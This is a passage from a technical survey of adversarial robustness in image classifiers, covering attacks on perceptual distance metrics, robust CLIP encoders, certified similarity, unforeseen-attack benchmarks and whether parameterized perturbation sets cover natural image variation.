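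| Augmentation | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C, with RLAT | ImageNet-100-C | ImageNet-100-C, with RLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 84.1% | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| DeepAugment | 85.3% | 87.8% | – | – |
| AugMix | 86.6% | 88.5% | 52.3% | 54.8% |
| AugMix with consistency loss | 88.6% | 89.6% | 59.3% | 61.1% |
| Stylized pictures | – | – | 53.7% | 54.3% |
| Adversarial noise training | – | – | 57.7% | 58.3% |

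DeepAugment distorts pictures by passing them through another network. The consistency loss penalizes a classifier for giving different predictions on different versions of the same picture. Adversarial noise training trains a noise generator to make the classifier fail.

RLAT gives a gain in every row. But on CIFAR-10-C, L2 training improves plain AugMix by 1.7 points, nearly as much as RLAT's 1.9. When AugMix includes the consistency loss, L2 training adds only 0.4 points and RLAT adds 1.0. Perturbing the inner layers therefore matters little with plain AugMix and accounts for more than half of a small gain with the consistency loss. AugMix gives a larger gain than RLAT when each is used alone, although some of its operations resemble the test corruptions.

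### How well LPIPS measures corruption

LPIPS has advantages over pixel distance for ordinary corruptions. At the highest severity in CIFAR-10-C, the average L2 distance is 12.95 for brightness changes and 10.20 for fog, yet fog causes far more errors. LPIPS ranks them correctly, at 0.132 for brightness and 0.332 for fog. From the mildest to the strongest level of elastic distortion, L2 distance falls from 7.37 to 4.76, while LPIPS rises from 0.168 to 0.198. Kireev and colleagues found that LPIPS follows a classifier's error rate more closely than L2 does for every category of corruption except noise.

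None of these corruptions was designed to fool the distance. An adversarial search is a harder test, because LPIPS comes from a neural network and inherits its weaknesses. The distance can fail in two ways:

- Two images that look the same may be far apart. The perturbation set then leaves out changes that nobody would notice, and training gives no guarantee against them.
- Two images that look different may be close together. The set then contains visibly altered pictures, possibly with a different correct label.

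### Images that look the same but measure far apart

*R-LPIPS* demonstrates the first failure by searching for small pixel changes that increase LPIPS as much as possible. When each value could change by at most 0.05, or about 13/255, nearly all ImageNet-100 validation images ended up at an LPIPS distance of more than 0.5 from their originals. The paper treats 0.5 as the point where people notice a difference, citing Laidlaw and colleagues. That threshold is doubtful here because the paper uses the original LPIPS formula, not their version. The size of the failure is therefore uncertain, but small pixel changes can clearly change LPIPS a lot.

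Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, compared several distances in a way that doesn't depend on their scales. They used sets of three small pictures, an original and two distorted copies, and kept the 12,227 sets in which all five human raters had picked the same copy as closer to the original. The attack altered that copy slightly until the distance ranked it as the farther one. It succeeded on 78% of the sets that LPIPS had ranked correctly, with no pixel value changing by more than about 4/255. Their counts give the share of all sets on which each distance still matches the raters:

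| Distance | No attack | Small change to all pixels | Change to one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 60.5% | 45.2% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 37.5% | 66.2% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 92.4% | 20.4% | 16.7% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 89.8% | 10.5% | 30.8% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 72.4% | 30.6% |

SSIM is an older formula that compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions. DISTS, like LPIPS, uses a neural network, but it compares overall statistics of the activations instead of matching them position by position. LPIPS was much better than L2 without an attack but much worse under either attack. DISTS resisted small changes to all pixels best but did poorly when one pixel changed a lot, so the ranking of the distances depends on the attack.

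An attacker can also fool a perceptual distance without access to it. Ghildyal and Liu took 2,726 smoothly warped pictures that had fooled the AlexNet version of LPIPS but looked unchanged on inspection, then added small pixel changes computed on the same version. The resulting pictures also reversed 43% of the VGG version's correct rankings and 33% of those by DISTS, but only 12% of those by L2.

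Newer distances have the same weakness. DreamSim combines the features of three large vision networks and adjusts them to match human judgements. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) tested it on NIGHTS, a collection of picture comparisons that involve pose, colour and the number of objects, and found that it matched people's choices 96.2% of the time. Attacks reduced this to 46.3% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and to 0.9% at a radius of 2. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour picture, moves each value by about a third of one step on the scale from 0 to 255.

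### Images that look different but measure close

The second failure matters more for training because it can put wrongly labelled pictures in the set. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) show this for CLIP in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They started from a grey image and changed it until its CLIP features were as similar as possible to those of a photograph. The result looked like noise, with nothing of the photograph in it.

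They also tested a filter that labels a picture by finding the most similar one among 1,500 labelled examples. With CLIP's features, the filter recognized 91.6% of sexually explicit pictures. When an attacker who had not seen the labelled examples could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, it recognized 4.2% and classed 89.0% as harmless. An explicit picture can therefore end up closer to harmless pictures than to other explicit ones, though it may still be far from the harmless ones.

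Neither experiment used LPIPS, which is probably harder to fool in this way because it also compares early layers, which keep much of an image's detail. Still, participants in a study by Laidlaw and colleagues noticed one perceptual attack three times as often as the other at the same LPIPS bound, so equal bounds do not guarantee equally visible changes.

### Adversarial training for the distance itself

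*R-LPIPS* proposes a replacement, also called R-LPIPS, that keeps AlexNet fixed and changes only the weights of its channels. It learns these weights from human comparisons, with an adversarial change of up to 8/255 added to one of the distorted pictures. On pictures distorted by neural networks, the original LPIPS scored 83.5% against human choices and R-LPIPS scored 83.0%. After an attack on one of the distorted pictures, the scores fell to 70.0% for LPIPS and 75.2% for R-LPIPS.

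The attack in these tests was probably weak. Altering both copies should lower the score at least as much as altering one, since the attacker can leave the other unchanged. Yet on deblurred pictures, R-LPIPS scored 57.5% when both copies were attacked and 53.6% when only the second was. In later tests by Croce and colleagues, an L-infinity attack with half the radius reduced the R-LPIPS score on NIGHTS from 71.6% to 16.2%. The two results are not directly comparable, because the later tests attacked the original picture instead of a copy, which affects both comparisons.

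*R-LPIPS* also uses the new distance to attack classifiers trained with perceptual adversarial training (PAT). At a bound of 0.5, this attack reduced accuracy to 0.0% for PAT-self and 0.2% for PAT-AlexNet, compared with 2.1% and 9.8% when the bound was set with plain LPIPS. But R-LPIPS assigns much smaller values than LPIPS to the same pixel changes, so a bound of 0.5 may allow larger changes, which would lower accuracy even if the new distance were no better. The paper relies on example pictures to show that the changes remain invisible.

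### A distance with a guarantee

Ghazanfari and colleagues designed LipSim so that small pixel changes provably cannot move it far. Its network f is 1-Lipschitz, which means that its output never changes by more than its input:

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2$$

The output always has length 1, and the distance d between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their outputs. If a person has to choose which of x₀ and x₁ is closer to x, LipSim's choice stays the same for every change to x with an L2 length below

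$$R=\frac{|d(x,x_0)-d(x,x_1)|}{\|f(x_0)-f(x_1)\|_2}$$

For example, if the two distances are 0.30 and 0.12 and the outputs for x₀ and x₁ are 0.6 apart, R is 0.3. Computing R requires no random sampling, unlike computing a certificate with randomized smoothing.

LipSim first learns to imitate DreamSim on ImageNet pictures, then trains on the human choices in NIGHTS. One version matched 82.9% of the choices, compared with DreamSim's 96.2%. It was both correct and certified on 66.4% of them at a radius of 36/255 (0.14), and on 23.5% at 108/255. Another version matched 85.6% of the choices without an attack and 72.2% under attack at a radius of 2, where DreamSim matched almost none.

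The guarantee addresses only the first failure. The Lipschitz condition limits the distance that a change δ can produce to ‖δ‖₂²/2, so every image within an L2 radius of 0.2 is also within a LipSim distance of 0.02. But the condition doesn't require any distance between images that look different, so a network that gave the same output for every picture would also satisfy it.

### Robust CLIP encoders

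Croce and colleagues instead train CLIP's image encoder adversarially. One version needs no labels. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one, training minimizes

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\|\phi_0(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

with ε = 4/255. The new encoder thus learns to give an altered picture the features that the original encoder gives the clean one. Another version uses ImageNet labels and raises the loss of CLIP's classification instead. The table compares both with earlier distances on NIGHTS and on BAPPS, the collection of small distorted patches that Zhang and colleagues made for LPIPS. The attacks alter the original picture, and guessing would give about 50%.

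| Distance | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, L-infinity 4/255 | NIGHTS, L2 3 | BAPPS | BAPPS, L-infinity 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| CLIP, original | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, robust without labels | 90.6% | 74.3% | 66.1% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
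| CLIP, robust with labels | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| CLIP, robust without labels, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

Adversarial training usually lowers a classifier's clean accuracy, but here it raised the distance's agreement with human choices even without an attack, by 3 to 7 points across the CLIP encoders. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features people cannot see and keeps those related to the picture's content. They also found that more attack steps did not lower the scores much and that a gradient-free attack was no more effective.

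The robust encoder also does better on the second failure. When the search for matching features started from a grey image, it produced a recognizable version of the photograph instead of noise. With this encoder, the filter recognized 75.0% of explicit pictures under attack, compared with 35.2% for R-LPIPS and 26.2% for LipSim.

The BAPPS results are less encouraging, because the best score under attack, 30.2%, is worse than guessing. (R-LPIPS and LipSim have identical scores under both attacks on BAPPS, which may be a copying error.) BAPPS compares fine distortions such as blur and compression. These are closer than the poses and object counts in NIGHTS to the changes a perceptual perturbation set is supposed to measure.

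These tests also measure only whether a distance ranks two pictures in the right order. A perturbation set needs a fixed radius that allows roughly the same amount of perceived change for every image and every kind of perturbation. A distance could rank nearly all pairs correctly and still need a different radius for warps than for recolouring.

*R-LPIPS* proposes training classifiers with its robust distance but leaves this to future work, and LipSim and the robust CLIP encoders were tested on human judgements and image retrieval. Training a classifier with a robust distance would take more computation, because every step of the inner search would pass through the distance network. A CLIP encoder is far larger than the AlexNet in LPIPS, and perceptual training was already about seven times slower than L2 training on CIFAR-10. RLAT's shortcut wouldn't help, because it perturbs the classifier's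 own layers and doesn't use a separate distance network.

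## What happens on perturbation families left out of training

Testing a network on perturbation families left out of training shows whether the training also protects against them, but the design of the test can easily determine the result.

### Designing a fair test

Held-out families that closely resemble the training families make the test too easy, as in Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 experiment.

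The strength of the test attack matters too. Kang and colleagues trained a network in an L2 ball and attacked it with smooth warps. It resisted small warps well, but larger ones showed that its robustness had not really carried over. Strengths are also hard to match between families, because a limit on warping and a limit on fog have different units. Kang and colleagues therefore compare each network with specialists. For an attack A at six strengths, the score is

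$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}$$

where Acc is the accuracy of the network under test and ATA is the best accuracy of any network trained against A itself. A network that averages 35% where the specialists average 70% scores 50.

Comparing the adversarially trained network with a second one trained on random perturbations from the same set shows how much the search for worst-case perturbations contributes. Random perturbations are also useful in testing because they show how much damage a family does without optimization. Reports should give clean accuracy alongside every robustness score, since a network can become more robust to a new attack and still make more mistakes overall.

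### Training on one attack and testing on others

In the 2020 revision of their 2019 paper, Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100 against eight attacks and tested them on all eight. Networks trained against a given attack scored above 80 on it, and often above 90. A summary score averages the results on six attacks: warps, JPEG, fog, snow, L1 changes and Gabor noise, which covers the picture with a striped texture. It leaves out L-infinity and L2, the attacks that most defences train on.

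| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity score | Average score, six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, radius 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, radius 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, radius 2400/255 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity 8/255 and L2 2400/255 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

Widening the L-infinity ball from 4/255 to 32/255 made the network steadily more robust to L-infinity changes but less robust to the other six attacks, a loss that testing only in the L-infinity ball would have missed. L2 training transferred better, with large gains against every attack except fog. Training on the worse of an L2 and an L-infinity attack took twice as much computation as L2 training and added almost no robustness. Training on L-infinity changes combined with warps did worse than training on moderate warps alone.

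Robustness to perturbations left out of training can also improve without adversarial training. AugMix raised a ResNet-50's average score from 13.2 to 23.2. The score rose from 15.8 to 28.6 on fog and from 11.9 to 24.7 on snow, but stayed at 1.8 on JPEG. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised its average score from 13.4 to 19.0.

### Nineteen unforeseen attacks

Kaufmann and colleagues expanded the benchmark in 2023 to 19 differentiable attacks, all but one of them new. They define unforeseen robustness as

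$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,A}\Big[\min_{x'\in S^{A}(x)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big]$$

where A is an attack drawn at random from a population and S^A(x) is its perturbation set. The bracket is 1 if the network f labels every member of that set correctly and 0 otherwise. The defender may not train on the test attacks and must let the attacker compute gradients through the network.

The main score on ImageNet-UA, their ImageNet benchmark, averages accuracy over a core set of eight attacks at medium strength. Kaufmann and colleagues chose these eight for their variety and because they work against networks of different sizes. Besides JPEG, snow, warps and Gabor noise, the core set contains:

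- wood: rings like those in timber, laid over the picture
- glitch: greyed-out horizontal bars with shifted colour channels
- kaleidoscope: coloured polygons with adjustable fills and edges
- pixel: blocks of averaged colour

The other 11, which include fog and blur, are for tuning defences and for fuller tests. The earlier version of the score included a comparison to specialists, but the new one is a plain average of accuracies, so an attack that defeats nearly every network adds little to the differences between their scores.

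To check that the attacks preserve labels, four raters chose a label for each picture. The majority label was correct for 91.2% of attacked pictures, 4.2 points lower than for clean ones. Accuracy was unusually low on glitch pictures, at 80.2%, and 16.0% of them were judged corrupted or ambiguous, so some errors on them are probably due to the pictures rather than the network.

### Which networks did well

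The table shows the average and four of the eight attacks. The L-infinity column uses gradient ascent at a radius of 4/255.

| Network and training | Unaltered | L-infinity | Average of eight | JPEG | Warps | Kaleidoscope | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 78.6% | 0.5% | 6.1% | 0.2% | 17.9% | 0.1% | 3.0% |
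| ResNet-50, L-infinity 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 11.8% | 0.7% | 15.6% |
| ResNet-50, L2 radius 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 11.9% | 0.3% | 15.4% |
| ViT-B/16, L-infinity 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 26.3% | 8.1% | 27.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 39.1% | 16.1% | 4.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 42.6% | 46.2% | 14.2% |

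CutMix is an augmentation that pastes part of one image into another. ConvNeXt-V2 and DINOv2 are large networks that were trained on unlabelled images before learning to classify, and neither had adversarial training.

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as a stronger baseline than L-infinity training. For the ResNet-50s in the table, the L2 network's advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the L2 network averages 10.2% and the L-infinity network 10.4%. The transform that produces JPEG's coefficients roughly preserves L2 length, so L2 training probably already covers perturbations similar to this attack's.

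Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy against Lp-bounded perturbations correlates with the unforeseen score, but across all networks it predicts that score poorly. ConvNeXt-V2-large has no measurable L-infinity robustness, yet its score is almost twice that of the L-infinity ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-V2 also beats the original ConvNeXt at similar sizes, by 14.9% to 9.7% with 89 million parameters and by 19.1% to 10.6% with 198 million. The newer version adds pretraining without labels and a normalization layer, and either could explain the improvement.

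The DINOv2 score may be too high. Under gradient ascent in the L-infinity ball, the model's accuracy fell only from 16.7% at a radius of 2/255 to 14.4% at 8/255, which suggests that the attack was getting stuck. Stronger attacks from AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.0% at every radius, while the L-infinity ResNet-50 kept 33.8% at 4/255. The eight core attacks use the same kind of gradient ascent, and Kaufmann and colleagues did not repeat them with a stronger search.

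The ranking changes when perturbations are drawn at random from the eight sets instead of optimized. On these, the ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 55.2% accuracy, the AugMix model 59.1%, the L2-trained model 43.2% and the L-infinity-trained model 40.6%. Lp training therefore raised worst-case accuracy by 8 to 12 points but lowered accuracy on random perturbations by 12 to 15. The ranking is similar on ImageNet-C, where AugMix also helped and Lp training hurt. Random search is still too weak to replace gradient attacks. In one check, a random search with 1,000 tries per picture left accuracy at 74.1%, while gradient ascent reduced it to 7.2%.

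### Methods designed for unforeseen attacks

Kaufmann and colleagues tested perceptual adversarial training on the 100-class version of the benchmark:

| Training | Unaltered | Average of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7% | 3.2% |
| L-infinity, radius 8/255 | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| L2, radius 4800/255 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| Perceptual | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| Perceptual, with regularization | 69.4% | 29.5% |

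Perceptual training beats L2 training by only 1.2 points here, even though its clean accuracy is 3.4 points higher. In the tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, perceptual training had more than twice the union accuracy of L2 training. Part of the difference comes from the measure, since weakness to a single attack can ruin union accuracy but lowers an average over eight attacks by at most 12.5 points. Another part comes from the choice of attacks, since perceptual training's lead in the earlier tests came from warps and recolouring, and the core set includes only warps.

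The last row adds the feature penalty from *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, describes the justification as a Lipschitz argument. In outline, let h(x) be the features, and suppose the loss changes by at most K for each unit of change in them. If S(x) is the set used in training, T(x) is an unforeseen set, and S(x) contains the original image, then

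$$\max_{x'\in T(x)}L(x')\;\le\;\max_{x''\in S(x)}L(x'')\;+\;K\max_{x'\in T(x)}\|h(x')-h(x)\|_2$$

Adversarial training reduces the first term on the right. The second depends on how far unforeseen changes move the features, which cannot be measured during training. The penalty limits feature changes over S(x), which may also keep them small over T(x). The inequality does not determine which sets this will work for, and *Position* notes that there is little theory on which new attacks a defence will resist. Stronger regularization also lowers clean accuracy, as in the drop from 75.0% to 69.4%.

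Changes to training that take less compute also helped on CIFAR-10-UA, the benchmark's small-image version. Training with PixMix alone, which blends images with patterns such as fractals, scored 15.0%. Adding PixMix to L-infinity training with a radius of 4/255 raised the score from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. Meta Noise Generation, which learns to produce training noise for several Lp balls at once, reached 51.1%. Kaufmann and colleagues compare this with 39.8% for L-infinity training and 21.4% for L2 training, but another of their L2 networks reached 45.8%. L-infinity training on a huge set of generated images reached 51.5%, so more data may provide much of the same benefit.

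### Unseen weather in a steering task

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, tested transfer on a network that predicts a steering angle from a single photograph of the road. They measured accuracy as the share of predictions within a tolerance of the true angle, averaged over six tolerances from 1.5 to 75 degrees. A poor network can still score around 50% because the widest tolerances are easy to meet.

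Training used blur, noise, lens distortion, and shifts in red, green, blue, hue, saturation and value. Shen and colleagues call these basis perturbations because they expect combinations of them to approximate more complicated changes. Gradients are hard to compute for lens distortion and some of the others, so the method searches over a few fixed levels of each perturbation.

To choose the levels, they began with ten candidates for blur, noise and distortion, and ten in each direction for the colour channels. They measured the accuracy MA of an ordinary network at each level, and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between the altered and original pictures. FID compares the statistics of a network's features over two collections of images. From each ten candidates they kept the mildest, the strongest and three in between, chosen to solve

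$$\max_{q_1<\dots<q_5}\;\min_i\Big(\big|\mathrm{MA}(q_{i+1})-\mathrm{MA}(q_i)\big|+\alpha\,\big|\mathrm{FID}(q_{i+1})-\mathrm{FID}(q_i)\big|\Big)$$

where α puts the two measures on a similar scale. The formula spreads the levels out by their effect, with more of them where accuracy falls quickly. Five levels worked about as well as eight and took less time.

Each round of training begins by measuring the current network's accuracy at every level of nine perturbations. The network then trains on the clean dataset plus nine altered copies, one for each perturbation at the level where accuracy was lowest. This inner search covers a small grid and picks one level for the whole dataset, not the worst level for each image. A final stage trains on clean images alone and stops if overall accuracy starts to fall. The network also receives each image's Fourier transform as an extra input channel,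 to help with blur and noise.

The held-out changes came from ImageNet-C. On SullyChen, a driving dataset of about 10,000 pictures, the average accuracies over five severities were:

| Held-out change | Ordinary | Trained on nine changes |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 55.8% | 81.4% |
| Frost | 52.5% | 82.6% |
| Fog | 53.0% | 66.4% |
| Motion blur | 66.0% | 83.9% |
| Zoom blur | 81.9% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 86.3% | 90.0% |
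| Pixelation | 88.2% | 90.3% |

Accuracy on clean pictures also rose by 2.1 points. The gains on snow and frost, which were not used in training, are large. But Shen and colleagues describe snow and frost as roughly a mixture of water drops, blur and whitening, and the training set contained two of the three. Motion and zoom blur are also similar to the Gaussian blur used in training.

Fog had the smallest gain of the three weather changes, even though the training set contained something like uniform fog. To lighten a channel, the method replaces each value v with α·255 + (1 − α)v. For a grey pixel, lightening the value channel this way gives the same result as the scattering formula for white fog with a transmission of 1 − α. The gain may have been smaller because ImageNet-C's fog has a cloudy texture.

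Plain augmentation on all the altered datasets, a control without the search, raised accuracy on the held-out changes by an average of 7.9 points, compared with 8.9 for AugMix and 13.8 for the full method. The method gained 9.1 points without the Fourier channel, so the search and the final clean stage account for only about one point of its advantage over plain augmentation, and the Fourier channel for nearly five. The search seems to have mattered more for random combinations of the nine training changes, where the method without the Fourier channel gained 17.7 points and plain augmentation gained 12.0.

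Variety mattered more for the held-out changes. A network trained only on the value channel gained 1.6 points, and one trained on value, blue and blur gained 2.8, compared with 13.8 for all nine. This comparison does not show which of the additional changes produced the larger gain.

On other datasets, the average gain on held-out changes was 32.7 points for Audi's driving data, 31.1 for Waymo's and 6.7 for a small dataset from Honda. AugMix gained 27.4, 29.1 and 6.0 points on the same three datasets. The study's headline gain of up to 77% is the largest for any single change and severity. All the held-out weather was computer-generated, and the network predicted steering angles for recorded images but did not drive a car. *AutoJoin* (2022), which presents a later method for the same task, calls the work of Shen and colleagues the state of the art in gradient-free training for steering.

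### Training on a single distortion

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) gave an early example of failed transfer in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They trained networks from scratch on pictures from 16 everyday categories, in some cases with only one type of distortion. Each network outperformed people on the distortion it had trained on but did very poorly on others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount.

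The two kinds of noise look similar to people, but a network could learn to ignore pure black and white pixels, which doesn't help when every pixel has changed. Geirhos and colleagues also tested people and three ordinary networks on 12 distortions. People did better on nearly all of them, even though they saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds and had probably never seen many of the distortions before. Broad robustness to unfamiliar changes is therefore possible, at least for human vision.

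Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, found a similar lack of transfer between blur and noise. They fine-tuned separate copies of an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 on 10,000 images with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. They trained each copy at one fixed perturbation strength and did not search for the worst case, although they call the method adversarial.

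Training on blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to between 72.5% and 75.3%, with the strongest blur helping most. It made almost no difference to accuracy on noisy pictures, and vice versa. Accuracy on clean pictures barely changed either. The tests used 1,000 pictures, so they could easily miss a transfer effect of one or two points. Gao and colleagues also compared the network's internal features for clean and blurred versions of the same picture and found them about as similar after training as before. This suggests that the network learned to use its existing features better on blurred pictures, which could explain why accuracy on noisy pictures did not improve.

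### Whether similarity explains transfer

One common explanation is that training against a perturbation helps with others that change the same range of spatial frequencies. Blur removes fine, high-frequency detail and noise adds it, while fog and reduced contrast mostly change the broad, low-frequency parts of a picture. This explanation is consistent with the lack of transfer between blur and noise in the vision transformer, and with the results of Kireev and colleagues, whose L2 training helped greatly against noise but hurt against fog and contrast.

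Frequency may predict some failures, but it is not a dependable rule. Salt-and-pepper and uniform noise both add fine detail, yet training on one did not help against the other. In Gokhale and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, training on blur also helped against noise, and it helped most against weather.

Grouping perturbations by how they look does not predict transfer much better. Snow and kaleidoscope both cover parts of the picture, but L2 training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 15.3 points against snow and by only 0.3 against kaleidoscope. The reason may be that kaleidoscope does much of its damage even without being optimized. In tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, random snow hardly affected a normally trained ResNet-50, but random kaleidoscope polygons reduced its accuracy to 6.3%. Random Gabor noise reduced it to 47.7%, the next lowest of the eight attacks. L2 and L-infinity training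 each raised accuracy by less than two points against kaleidoscope and Gabor noise, and by at least 4.9 points against each of the other six attacks.

Lp training thus seems to transfer best when a perturbation family lowers accuracy mainly through fine adjustments aimed at the network, regardless of how the images look. It doesn't teach a network to recognize an object behind large coloured shapes. DINOv2 did far better against kaleidoscope (46.2%) and Gabor noise (29.9%), though its weakness under AutoAttack makes those figures uncertain. The evidence for this pattern comes from only eight attacks and mostly from one architecture. The pattern also doesn't explain why L2 training gained little against fog in the tests by Kang and colleagues, even though the attacker optimized the fog.

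## Whether a parameterized set can cover natural variation

Computer programs generated most of the held-out perturbations in these tests. Real fog, dusk and camera shake have no exact formula, and *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) calls measuring robustness to every possible corruption an ill-posed problem that lacks a formal description. But if a perturbation set comes close to every natural variant of a picture, we can say precisely how well a network trained on the set must do on those variants.

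### A bound on the loss outside the set

Let x̃ be a natural variant of x with the same label y, and let x′ be the member of S(x) nearest to it. Suppose that the distance between them is at most h, and that the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance. Then

$$L(\theta,\tilde x,y)\;\le\;L(\theta,x',y)+K\,\mathrm{dist}(x',\tilde x)\;\le\;\max_{x''\in S(x)}L(\theta,x'',y)+Kh$$

The first step uses the limit on how fast the loss can change. The second step holds because x′ is in S(x), so its loss can't exceed the maximum there. Adversarial training lowers the maximum, and a better transformation lowers h. If the right-hand side is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the network gives the correct label a probability above one half and so classifies x̃ correctly.

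This is the best argument for coverage, because the set only has to come close to each real photograph of fog, not contain it exactly. Whether it comes close enough is a quantitative question.

For their learned set of CIFAR-10 corruptions, Wong and Kolter report an approximation error of 0.005. (An appendix also lists 0.006 after a gradient search, which is odd, because the search started from the solution with the lower error.) The appendix confirms that these figures are squared errors averaged over the pixel values. With 3,072 values per picture, the typical L2 gap is

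$$\sqrt{0.005\times 3{,}072}\approx 3.9$$

This gap amounts to a change of about 0.07, or 18/255, in every value. The usual L2 radii for attacks on CIFAR-10 are 0.5 and 1. The gap is not much smaller than 4.76, the average distance Kireev and colleagues measured between a clean image and its strongest elastic distortion.

For the bound to be useful at h = 3.9, the loss would have to stay below 0.69 after any pixel change of that length to x′. Deep networks are far too sensitive for this. Laidlaw and colleagues' L2-trained CIFAR-10 network kept only 47.8% accuracy against changes of length 1. The bound's first term is also too large. Wong and Kolter's adversarially trained network misclassified 44.4% of pictures under attacks at a latent radius of 10.2, so the worst loss in the full set is above 0.69 for at least that share of pictures.

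Yet the same network correctly labelled 90.3% of the real corrupted images. The bound assumes that the gap between x′ and x̃ points in the most harmful direction, and there is no particular reason to expect a decoder's reconstruction error to do so. The bound's failure is therefore not evidence that training on a learned set fails, but it does mean that a small approximation error can't guarantee success.

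Changing the distance measure doesn't remove the problem. The bound holds for any distance, and one that tracks what affects the network will have a smaller K, but h becomes harder to control. In the extreme case, the distance between two images could be the difference in their losses. K would then be 1, and h would be the unknown quantity that the bound was meant to limit. LPIPS is less extreme, although changes too small to see can still produce a large LPIPS distance.

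### Few parameters and many pixels

A set with k parameters forms a surface of at most k dimensions in the space of pixel values. Fog with two parameters gives a surface of at most two dimensions in a space of 3,072. Wong and Kolter's lighting model uses a latent code of 256 numbers for images with 70,125 pixel values. Surfaces with fewer dimensions than the pixel space have no volume in it, so nearly every possible image lies off them.

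A parameterized set doesn't need to cover most possible images, which look like static, but it also misses natural variants. Camera noise alone moves them off the surface that the set forms. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per value moves a CIFAR-10 picture by about 1.1 in L2 distance. A flat surface with 500 dimensions can match only about 16% of the squared length of that noise, leaving a distance of about 1.0. Clouds, shadows and passing cars add further differences that a fog or lighting parameter doesn't describe.

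The reply to this argument is that training doesn't need to visit every image. It needs to stop the network from relying on features that natural variation disturbs, and a small set may be enough for that. A linear classifier shows how. Suppose it computes a score w·x and predicts class +1 or −1 from the sign, and the perturbation set adds the same amount d, between −0.1 and 0.1, to every pixel value. For a picture with label y, the worst margin in the set is

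$$\min_{|d|\le 0.1}\;y\sum_i w_i(x_i+d)\;=\;y\sum_i w_i x_i-0.1\,\Big|\sum_i w_i\Big|$$

Adversarial training therefore pushes the sum of the weights towards zero. If the sum reaches zero, no brightness shift changes the score, whether d is 0.1 or 0.5 and whether the picture is sharp or blurred. Searching a short line segment around each training picture has then made the classifier stable over a much larger region.

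The reply has a limit, because the classifier in the same example can still be sensitive to tint. A warmer tint that adds d to the red values and subtracts d from the blue ones changes the score by d times the difference between the sum of the red weights and the sum of the blue weights. That difference can be large even when all the weights add up to zero. Training on a small set therefore helps with natural changes that disturb the same features, but may do nothing for the rest. A deep network can also learn a separate rule for each kind of perturbation, which a linear classifier can't.

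### Measuring the gap in a network's features

If shared features matter more than pixel distance, then the gap h should be measured in features. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, did something close to this for data augmentation. They describe a transformation t by its average effect on the last hidden layer f̂ of an ordinary classifier:

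$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

The minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|$$

where A is a sample of 100,000 transformations from the scheme and c is a random draw of the corruption. This resembles h, but it measures the distance to the average corruption instead of the most distant one.

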